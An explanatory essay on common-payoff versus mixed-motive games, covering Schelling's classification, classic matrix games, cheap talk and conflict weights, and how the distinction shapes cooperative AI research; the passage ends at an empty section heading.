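# Common-payoff and mixed-motive games: where is cooperation hardest?

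## What separates common-payoff games from mixed-motive games?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. Game theorists call these situations games and the parties players, whether the game is chess, a wage negotiation, or two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. In a common-payoff game, every outcome is exactly as good for one player as for all the others, so no player has a reason to work against another. In a mixed-motive game, the players agree about some pairs of outcomes and disagree about others. For example, a union and an employer both want to avoid a ruinous strike, but they want different wages. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the contrast in 1960, and in 2020 Dafoe and colleagues made it the first dimension of their research agenda on cooperative AI.

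A game consists of players, the options open to each, and their payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, counting whatever that player cares about, not just money. Each player's payoffs have their own scale, and doubling them all or adding ten to each doesn't change that player's choices. A payoff matrix can fully describe a game between two players with a few options each. One player's options label the rows, the other's label the columns, and each cell lists both players' payoffs for that pair of options.

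A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about it: if everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, and the forecast would fail. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Such improvements can still be possible at an equilibrium, since a change that would help everyone may need several players to move at once.

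### Three versions of a railway journey

In the 1950s theorists sorted games into zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and nonzero-sum games, meaning all the rest. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) objected that this division lacks symmetry because it gives pure conflict its own category but groups the opposite extreme with strikes, price wars and traffic jams. He had published the argument two years earlier in an article, *The strategy of conflict. Prospectus for a reorientation of game theory*.

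Schelling used an example already famous among game theorists. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. Schelling described three ways of rewarding them but gave no numbers. The payoffs below are the simplest that fit his descriptions, with Canterbury and Dover as the stations. Holmes's payoff comes first in each cell.

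In the first version Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one.

| Pure conflict | Moriarty: Dover | Moriarty: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes: Dover | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Holmes: Canterbury | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

No cell here is a Nash equilibrium, because in every cell one of the two men wishes he had chosen the other station. In the only equilibrium, each man tosses a fair coin, so his opponent has nothing to exploit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analyzed a version with more detailed payoffs in 1944. They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes at either station, −50 if Holmes reached Dover alone and could escape abroad, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty rode on. Moriarty should then choose Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, since those probabilities make the other man's expected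 payoff the same at either station. The two men meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* quotes the resulting line, "Sherlock Holmes is as good as 48% dead", from their book.

The second version rewards both men for getting off at the same station, whichever it is.

| Common payoff | Moriarty: Dover | Moriarty: Canterbury |
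|---|---|---|
| Holmes: Dover | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Holmes: Canterbury | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither man can gain by deceiving the other in this game, but they can still fail to meet. Both meetings are equilibria and equally good, so the men cannot use the payoffs to choose between them. If each tosses a coin, they miss each other half the time.

In the third version, both still want to meet, but Holmes would rather meet at Dover and Moriarty at Canterbury.

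| Mixed motives | Moriarty: Dover | Moriarty: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes: Dover | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Holmes: Canterbury | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going from a missed meeting to a meeting at either station is a Pareto improvement, but going from a meeting at Dover to one at Canterbury is not, because Holmes loses one point and Moriarty gains one. In the common-payoff version, a single telegram naming either station solves the problem, and neither man minds who sends it. In the mixed-motive version, the sender gets his favourite station, so each man wants to send the telegram and not receive one. In the pure-conflict version, a truthful telegram can only harm its sender.

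Schelling argued that all three are games of strategy in the same strict sense. Holmes and Moriarty each have a best choice that depends on what they expect the other to do, so each has to guess what the other guesses he will guess.

### The diagram and the test

Schelling proposed classifying games by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a pure-conflict game, the points lie along a falling line because one payoff goes down as the other goes up. In a common-interest game, they lie along a rising line. In a mixed game, the line joining at least one pair of points falls and the line joining at least one other pair rises. The points for the third railway journey, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), form a triangle.

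This gives a test for any two-player matrix, which compares every pair of cells. The players agree about a pair if moving from one cell to the other raises both payoffs or lowers both, and they disagree if it raises one and lowers the other. Agreement on every pair means pure common interest, disagreement on every pair means pure conflict, and some of each means mixed motives. A two-by-two matrix has six pairs. In the third journey, the players disagree about one pair (the two meetings) and agree about four (each meeting against each failure to meet), while the last pair compares two identical failures. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the best-known puzzles of the field, are all mixed-motive games by this test.

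The test doesn't classify pairs of outcomes where one player has a preference and the other is indifferent, because the line between the two points is then flat or vertical. It also doesn't measure how much the players' preferences conflict. A game with thousands of pairs is mixed whether all but one rise or all but one fall, although the players agree about almost every pair in the first case and disagree about almost every pair in the second.

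Schelling's common-interest category is a little wider than the common-payoff game because it requires only that the players rank all outcomes identically. Two partners who split every profit seventy to thirty meet this requirement, although their payoffs differ unless the profit is zero. Schelling added that the shared ranking must be evident to the players. Otherwise each may suspect the other's messages, which creates a conflict over information.

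### When a pure game stops being pure

Schelling put two qualifications in a footnote, and both of them narrow the pure categories considerably.

Two players who rank every outcome identically can still disagree when chance is involved. Suppose two partners face a bad outcome worth (0, 0), a middling one worth (4, 8) and a good one worth (10, 10). If they must choose between the middling outcome and a coin toss between the good and the bad, the toss is worth 5 to each of them on average. The partner who values the middling outcome at 4 prefers the toss, but the partner who values it at 8 does not. Similarly, opponents with exactly opposite rankings can agree. If the outcomes are (0, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 0), a coin toss between the extremes is worth an average of 5 to each, so both prefer the outcome that gives them 7.

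For a game to stay pure once the players can randomise, Schelling concluded, its points must lie on a *straight* line. Any average of two points on a straight line is also on the line, so no lottery can create an agreement or a disagreement that was not there before. For pure conflict the claim was a piece of folklore, which theorists had used since the 1950s. Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou complained in 2009 that nobody had written out a proof, and supplied one for games with finitely many options. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, proved it in more general form. If whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, across randomised choices as well as definite ones, then the payoffs obey

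u₂ = −αu₁ + β, with α greater than zero.

One of their two proofs is short. It starts with two outcomes that differ in payoff, which have exactly one falling line through them. By the 2009 result, any third outcome lies on a single falling line with these two. That must be the same line, so every outcome lies on it. Khan and colleagues also warn that opposed rankings of the unrandomised outcomes are not enough, as the example of the two enemies shows.

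Reversing the sign of one player's payoffs turns this into a theorem about common interest. If two players rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way, their payoffs lie on a rising straight line. Each player's payoff scale can be chosen independently, so the payoffs can be rescaled to be equal, which makes the game a common-payoff game. If the players rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about some lotteries, their shared ranking hides a disagreement about risk.

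The footnote's other qualification concerns moves that the matrix leaves out. Suppose two partners have a project worth (10, 10) if it succeeds, and one can credibly threaten to wreck it unless the other hands over 3. The payment adds an outcome at (7, 13), to the upper left of the original point. The line between the two points slopes down, so the game is now mixed. Threats of mutual damage and offers of compensation have a similar effect in a pure-conflict game, because they add points off the falling line and give the opponents something to bargain over.

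Two pure conflicts can form a mixed-motive game when the players face them at the same time. Suppose the first dispute is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the second is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob. If each wins the dispute they care about more, the payoffs are (3, 3), while the opposite split gives (1, 1). Schelling noted that the room for negotiation vanishes only if the lines plotting each dispute's possible payoffs have the same slope, which happens when both players value the two disputes in the same ratio.

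Whether a game is common-payoff therefore depends on the complete list of possible outcomes. A model can show two people in a common-payoff game when they are actually in a mixed-motive one, because the modeller left out the possibility of holding out for a larger share. Pure conflict also depends on which outcomes are possible. Schelling thought that, even in war, it would arise only if the war was one of complete extermination.

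### A name for the middle

English has "partners" for people who share all their interests and "opponents" for people who share none, but Schelling could find no good word for the relation between a union and an employer, or between two nuclear powers. He considered "imperfect-correlation game", found it dull, and settled on "bargaining game" or "mixed-motive game". He explained that "mixed" describes each player's relation to the other, who is both someone to rely on and someone to contend with. The players themselves may have no doubt or conflict about what they want. "Nonzero-sum" is too broad a term for these games, because it also includes games of pure common interest.

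The idea was less obvious at the time than it may seem now. In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalled John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, telling him how much the book had helped his thinking. Strachey had always known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but he had assumed they were separable and had not realised that both could be part of the structure of one situation.

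### Are common-payoff games trivial?

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose *Games and Decisions* (1957) was a standard text, called the case in which players' preferences coincide trivial and treated such players as a single individual. There is a sound argument for this. If two people want exactly the same thing and can agree on a plan beforehand, they only need to find the best plan, which one person could do alone.

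Schelling's reply challenged the condition about agreeing beforehand. Partners who cannot talk, or cannot divide up the task in time, are still two minds, and each must guess what the other expects. He proposed charades as the standard example of such a game, as chess is for pure conflict. He also described an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz with two opposing teams of three. Teammates sat apart and could speak only by telephone, all six telephones were on one line, and nobody could arrange a code in advance. Each team had a single goal but could not act as a single player, because the other team heard everything its members said to each other.

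Both positions hold on their own assumptions, but they differ on whether the partners can settle on a plan before they act. A more persistent form of the problem appears in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low; they get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Both can see that they should choose High. But both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to choose Low does best by choosing Low too, so the equilibrium concept alone does not justify choosing High. Schelling and the philosopher D. H. Hodgson held that success in such games requires more than the conventional principles of individual rationality. David Gauthier argued in 1975 that those principles are enough. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, finds that Gauthier's later theory of rational cooperation,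 which openly departs from those principles, has much in common with the views he had opposed.

Myerson claims that the book was the link between Nash's work around 1950 and the revival of equilibrium analysis by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in the 1960s. This is a strong claim, and Myerson wrote the paper for a conference in Schelling's honour, but the evidence is specific. In a 1961 footnote answering Schelling's criticism, Harsanyi promised to extend his bargaining theory to games without binding agreements. Selten wrote in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises. Schelling himself had hoped to turn game theorists towards practical problems, but by 1980 he thought that most of them had stayed with the mathematics.

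Common payoffs had their own literature, which Schelling knew and cited. It began with Jacob Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and Marschak and Radner later developed it into a book, *Economic theory of teams* (1972). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. For example, two warehouse managers in one firm might each see only the local stock. Team theory works out who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should follow. It assumes the advance planning that Schelling's separated partners lack, but many problems remain even so. Theodore Groves pointed out that standard team problems exclude incentive problems, because the members have no conflict of interest. He went on to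 apply the same methods to organisations whose employees pursue their own goals, where even the best rule in theory is of little use unless the employees also have a reason to follow it.

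## What goes wrong as players' interests diverge?

Like members of a team, players whose interests diverge can fail because they plan badly or lack information. They can also fail because one of them has a reason to mislead, hold out or break an agreement. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates these problems with four small games and pairs each with something that would help. In the matrices below, Row's payoff comes first.

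### Four games and their remedies

In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers each choose between working on problem C and problem D.

| One-sided assurance | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row: D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either problem as long as the two work together. Both choosing C is the only equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for either of them. But if Row doesn't know Column's payoffs and puts the chance that Column will pick C below about 52%, Row expects to do better by choosing D. Both then end up worse off than if both had chosen C. Once Row learns Column's payoffs, Row can predict that Column will choose C and do the same.

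Understanding is not enough in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Column: Stag | Column: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row: Hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A lone stag hunter loses 1.2, so hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 55% likely to hunt stag too. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either should therefore hunt hare. Communication helps here because if Row says "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is stag, which gives Row a reason to hunt stag as announced. Row also has no reason to lie, since a hare is worth 0 to Row whatever Column does. If the payoffs were slightly different, so that hare hunters did better when the other player hunted stag, they would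 want to say "stag" whatever they planned, and the announcement would be less convincing.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other.

| Chicken | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Swerve | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Row: Straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without randomising, there are two equilibria, and in each one driver swerves while the other goes straight. Each driver wants to be the one who goes straight. Row can announce "straight", but Column can pretend not to hear or believe it, so they may crash however long they talk. Row can commit instead by locking the steering wheel in full view, which leaves Column to choose between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing. But both drivers may lock their wheels and crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, lists such incompatible commitments among the reasons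 intelligent agents might end up in a fight that neither wants.

The last game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where C now means cooperating and D defecting.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row: D | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player 0.5 more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 1. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect, is a social dilemma. Row would be making a mistake by committing to cooperate unconditionally, because Column would defect and collect 1.5. Row needs to commit to cooperating if and only if Column does. Column then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

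Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation, without a contract. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 0.5 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, when the other retaliates. The defector therefore loses on average if the chance of a next round is above one in three. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the players must coordinate on the better one. Cooperation can also unravel if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

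Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" for the rules, from informal norms to constitutions, that support cooperation when players cannot manage it by themselves. Institutions can help players settle on one equilibrium, or they can change the payoffs. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, conjectures that changing the payoffs is the harder and more important problem.

### Is the Stag Hunt a game of common interest?

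Schelling's test, which compares every pair of outcomes, classifies all four games as mixed-motive, though the counts differ a good deal.

| Game | Pairs on which players agree | Pairs on which they disagree | Pairs with one player indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The hunters disagree only about the two failed hunts. If one of them must come home with nothing, each would rather it were the other. Many authors ignore this disagreement. For example, *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) describes the Stag Hunt as having no conflict of interest.

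This usage follows a looser definition from *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989), in which a two-player game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The Stag Hunt qualifies because both hunters get 1 when they hunt stag together and less in every other outcome. The one-sided assurance game narrowly fails to qualify because Row also gets 1 when both choose D. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) keeps to the strict sense, in which a game has common interests only if the players' payoffs are always equal.

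Aumann and Sorin chose their definition because of a theorem about repeated play. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed rule with a limited memory of past moves. Then every equilibrium in which the players do not randomise gives both of them close to their best payoff. The theorem requires the players to agree only about the best outcome. In a stag hunt played once, however, the risk of hunting stag depends on the payoffs when the hunt fails, so the looser definition leaves out part of what makes the game difficult.

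### Turning the conflict up and down

Counting pairs shows where players disagree but not how much. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) provide a way to measure the amount of disagreement. They split every two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If A is Row's payoff in some cell and B is Column's, the common part is (A + B)/2 for both players. The conflict part is (A − B)/2 for Row and (B − A)/2 for Column.

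Kalai and Kalai give an example in which two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better on the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. The common part of that outcome is $200 each, and the conflict part moves $100 from the second vendor to the first. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, their total would rise from $400 to $680, but the second vendor's earnings would fall to $80. Kalai and Kalai propose that the first vendor pay the second $160 to go, which requires a binding agreement and a way to transfer money.

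The split also makes it possible to vary the conflict while leaving the common part alone. Multiply the conflict part by a conflict weight, λ. At λ = 1 the game is the original one, and at λ = 0 it is a common-payoff game. In between, the players act as if they cared somewhat about each other: at λ = 0.5, each counts the other's original payoff a third as heavily as their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

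| Prisoner's Dilemma with conflict weight λ | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| Row: C | 1, 1 | 0.5 − λ, 0.5 + λ |
| Row: D | 0.5 + λ, 0.5 − λ | 0, 0 |

Switching from cooperation to defection changes a player's payoff by λ − 0.5, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the better choice when λ is below 0.5. The game is still mixed-motive in that range because each player would rather be the lone defector than the lone cooperator, but neither has any reason to defect.

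Removing the conflict of interest from the Stag Hunt solves only part of the problem. Hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so with a probability above (0.6 + 0.6λ)/2.2. This threshold is 55% in the original game (λ = 1) and half that, 27%, without the conflict (λ = 0). Hunters still need some confidence in each other at λ = 0 because a failed hunt lowers both their payoffs by 0.6. Both hunting hare also remains an equilibrium.

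Chicken has no safe range above λ = 0, because a driver who goes straight against one who swerves earns an extra λ/2. If the drivers have no way to decide who should give way, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes straight with probability λ/2. They therefore crash with probability λ²/4, which is one time in four at λ = 1 and one time in 400 at λ = 0.1. The crash probability grows more slowly than the gain from going straight. Schelling's test gives the same count at both values, three agreements and three disagreements.

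The one-sided assurance game gets harder in one respect as the conflict shrinks, because the two researchers face a new coordination problem. Below λ = 1/3, both choosing D becomes a second equilibrium. Column, who used to insist on C, now cares enough about Row's payoff to choose D if Row seems likely to do so.

All these thresholds assume that one point of payoff means the same for both players, as it does for Kalai and Kalai, who measure payoffs in money. Doubling Column's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not affect how anyone should play the original game, but it moves the threshold for defection to about 0.71 for Row and 0.2 for Column. The value of λ at which cooperation fails therefore depends on how the players' payoffs are scaled relative to each other. Under any such rescaling, the label "mixed-motive" still covers both a Prisoner's Dilemma in which everyone should cooperate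 and one in which everyone should defect, so the label does not determine how hard cooperation is.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a further complication for agents that learn by trial and error. When a team receives one shared reward, its members cannot easily tell whose action earned it. Separate rewards are easier to learn from, but games with separate rewards have many suboptimal equilibria.

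### How conflict erodes cheap talk

The announcements in the Stag Hunt and Chicken are cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and don't themselves lower the sender's payoff. Schelling had noticed that such messages work very differently between partners than between opponents. According to *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024), the cases between these extremes prompted Crawford and Sobel to build the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

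In the simplest version, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an uninformed decision-maker chooses an action. The decision-maker wants the action to equal the number. The expert wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that player's ideal. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a head office that sets a factory's capacity on the advice of a regional manager who wants a bigger division.

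Full honesty cannot last. If head office took every report at face value, the manager would add b to the truth, and head office would learn to subtract it again. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the number. At the border between two intervals, the expert must be indifferent between the two actions that the neighbouring messages would produce. In this version of the model, that condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. The intervals must also fit between 0 and 1, so N distinct messages are possible only if

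2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, for instance, three messages are possible, meaning "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The high reports are the vaguest because the expert is tempted to make them when they are false.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Decision-maker's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
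| 0.25 | 1, so nothing learned | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, calculated with Jain and Roy's formulas for the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of only a hundredth of the range, the expert can convey at most seven distinct messages, even with an unlimited vocabulary. This hurts the expert as well as the decision-maker. Before the expert learns the number, both would prefer the equilibrium with more messages, but the expert cannot credibly promise not to exaggerate. The table shows the best case, because there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores everything the expert says.

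How quickly talk becomes less informative depends on what the players are talking about. If the number can take only four values, each a quarter apart, the expert cannot exaggerate by less than a quarter, and full honesty survives any bias up to one eighth. Wolitzky also presents a case from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which the seller of two goods wants a sale regardless of quality. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both goods are excellent, but the seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so the seller can credibly say which is better. In their example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves both parties better off.

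### Which cooperative outcome is fair?

Players who understand each other and can make binding agreements may still disagree about which agreement to make. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several such outcomes. In one of them, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky.

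| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the payoffs were symmetric, as they were when Holmes and Moriarty each preferred a different station, the players could toss a coin that both can see. That would treat them equally without reducing their total payoff. Here the payoffs are asymmetric, and reasonable principles conflict. Bach gives the highest total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between the two concerts gives the highest product of average payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is the criterion John Nash proposed for bargaining. Stastny and colleagues call it "normative disagreement" when each side follows a defensible principle and the principles lead to different outcomes. This disagreement disappears when the conflict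 weight λ is below 1/3, because both players then prefer Bach.

The experiment imitated two companies that train AI agents separately and then let them meet. The agents were simple learning programs, only some of them neural networks, and each learned one game from scratch. Some used a version of tit-for-tat that first learns to cooperate according to a chosen principle and then punishes departures from it. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins. In games with several cooperative outcomes, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same principle and much worse if they had learned different ones.

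The most detailed results come from a second coin game. The players can collect one kind of coin only by stepping on it together, which produces the highest total but favours one of them. A principle that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player take a private coin from time to time. On a scale where 0 is failure and 1 is the best result under one of the principles, pairs scored 0.82 if both maximised the total and 0.95 if both also penalised inequality. One mismatched pairing scored 0.12, but 0.92 when the two players exchanged principles. This is probably because a mismatch does harm only when the disadvantaged player takes private coins and the other regards this as theft. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents mistaking moves that followed a fair principle for defection and punishing them.

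As a remedy, they built agents that accept more than one principle and check for an honest disagreement before they punish. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91. But an agent that will accept either principle ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each side has a reason to be stubborn.

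## How does the distinction guide cooperative AI research?

Cooperative AI is research on how AI can help people, machines and organisations improve their joint welfare. When Dafoe and colleagues proposed it as a distinct field in 2020, they sorted its problems first by how far the parties' interests agree. They drew on Schelling, on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and on a 2005 classification of two-player games by David Robinson and David Goforth. Their scheme ranges from pure common interest to pure conflict, with a broad middle of mixed motives.

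Dafoe and colleagues hold that cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, and that mixed motives bring problems of trust, deception and commitment. Neither claim implies that cooperation is hardest in mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues also expected work on common-interest games to be fruitful, and their main complaint was that machine learning researchers paid too much attention to pure conflict.

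The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures and with Dafoe among its trustees, works from a stronger view. In its call for *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation said it believes the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives. It also describes mixed-motive problems as particularly important and difficult in *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its online curriculum. There are four arguments for concentrating on these problems: mixed motives are common, researchers have neglected mixed-motive problems, companies have less reason to solve them, and more capable AI may make them worse.

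### How common are mixed motives?

Dafoe and colleagues support the first argument by counting the games in which two players have two options each and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 matrices. Swapping the rows, the columns or both only relabels the options, so every game appears four times and there are 576 / 4 = 144 different games.

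For each of Row's possible rankings, exactly one of Column's 24 rankings is identical and exactly one is the reverse. Pure common interest and pure conflict therefore account for 24 matrices each, or 6 games each. The other 132 games, 92% of the total, are mixed. The pure cases are much rarer in larger games. With three options each, there are nine outcomes, and two rankings drawn at random have a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching. Dafoe and colleagues add that pure conflict hardly exists among three or more players. If Ann's gain is always Bob's loss, and Bob's loss is always Carol's gain, then Ann and Carol gain together and can cooperate against Bob.

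But mixed games are not always difficult. In 18 of the 132 mixed games, the players disagree about only one of the six pairs of outcomes. Sorting all 144 games by their equilibria, ignoring randomised choices, gives a rough idea of how many pose a problem.

| Equilibria | Common interest | Mixed motives | Pure conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, and no other outcome is better for both | 4 | 93 | 4 |
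| One, but another outcome is better for both | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Two, one of them better for both | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Two, and the players disagree about which is better | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| All games | 6 | 132 | 6 |

In 93 of the mixed-motive games, players who pursue only their own interests reach an outcome that they could not both improve on. The other 39 (30%) are troublesome. They include the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of 7 games with a single bad equilibrium, and Chicken, one of 9 with two equilibria that the players disagree over. Among the common-interest games, 2 of 6 are troublesome, and both resemble Hi-Lo. Troublesome games are therefore about as common in one class as in the other, but mixed-motive games have more kinds of problem.

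A more basic objection to the argument is that counting the kinds of game doesn't show how often people play each one. People pass each other in corridors, keep to one side of the road and take turns to speak many times a day, and their interests almost coincide when they do. A few kinds of game could therefore account for most interactions. The foundation, however, maintains that virtually all human interactions are mixed-motive, including those within families and sports teams. Schelling thought much the same, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of his 2005 award.

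The disagreement is partly about how much detail to include when describing an occasion. Two people in a corridor both want to avoid a collision, but each might slightly prefer that the other step aside. That preference is enough to make the game mixed-motive, although its conflict weight λ would be close to zero.

Common-payoff games may also be more frequent among AI agents than among people. Two people seldom want exactly the same thing, but a developer can give many agents an identical goal. In a 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the foundation and its partners acknowledge that most groups of AI agents today are teams controlled by a single actor. They expect agents with different owners to become more common, so for AI, the claim that mixed-motive games are more frequent is mainly a forecast.

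### Have researchers neglected them?

The best-known successes of multi-agent AI before 2020 came in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict when played by two players. Dafoe and colleagues checked whether the wider literature had the same slant. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to guess what kind of situation each multi-agent paper studied, then compared how often different fields cited each kind. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

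The paper describes its keywords as a rough proxy. A more serious limit is that its figures measure an excess of research on pure conflict, not a shortage of research on mixed motives. Even in machine learning, most multi-agent citations went to work on other kinds of games, and we can't tell from the reported shares how many of those concerned common interest. The analysis therefore supports moving effort away from games like chess, but it doesn't favour social dilemmas over team games.

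Pure conflict attracted researchers for good technical reasons. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program can look for the strategy that does best against the most damaging reply. That strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, and the program can find it efficiently if the payoff matrix is not too large. The players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, because any equilibrium strategy for one forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. None of this holds in general once cooperation is possible. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who follows one convention will crash into a driver who follows the other. Research on conflict can still be useful elsewhere. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that came from work on poker, later improved performance in mixed-motive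 games.

The claim that researchers neglected mixed motives in particular rests more on expert judgement than on counting. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued that multi-agent researchers should study mixed motives as well as common interest. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues saw reinforcement learning research moving from zero-sum games towards cooperative ones such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own. They also saw some growth in mixed-motive work. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, still find that test environments cover mixed-motive games less systematically than common-payoff and zero-sum games. However, they list several environments that do cover mixed motives, including Melting Pot, a collection of dozens of simulated worlds, so the neglect is partial.

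### Will companies solve the common-interest cases?

In its curriculum, the foundation argues that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress on fully cooperative problems than on mixed-motive ones. A firm that runs a fleet of warehouse robots pays for every collision between them, so it has reason to prevent collisions. But if several firms' agents fish the same lake, each firm gains from its own overfishing and bears only part of the damage. No single firm would recover the cost of solving the problem for all of them.

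This is a good reason for the foundation to prefer mixed-motive problems, since it tries to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, but it isn't evidence that those problems are harder. An easy problem can remain unsolved because nobody profits from solving it, even while many companies work on a very hard one.

The division between commercial and charitable problems is also less clear than the one between common and mixed interests. Two carmakers may both want their cars to avoid each other and still need a convention that neither can impose alone. Companies can also profit from solving mixed-motive problems, as online marketplaces do by giving buyers and sellers who might cheat each other enough confidence to trade.

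The foundation also considers the objection that the whole enterprise is unnecessary because developers could simply build friendly, altruistic agents. It replies that agents that are strategic and hard to exploit as well as helpful can be profitable. When it wrote the unit, however, it regarded language models as very accommodating and saw no salient harm from social dilemmas among them.

### Will more capable AI solve them?

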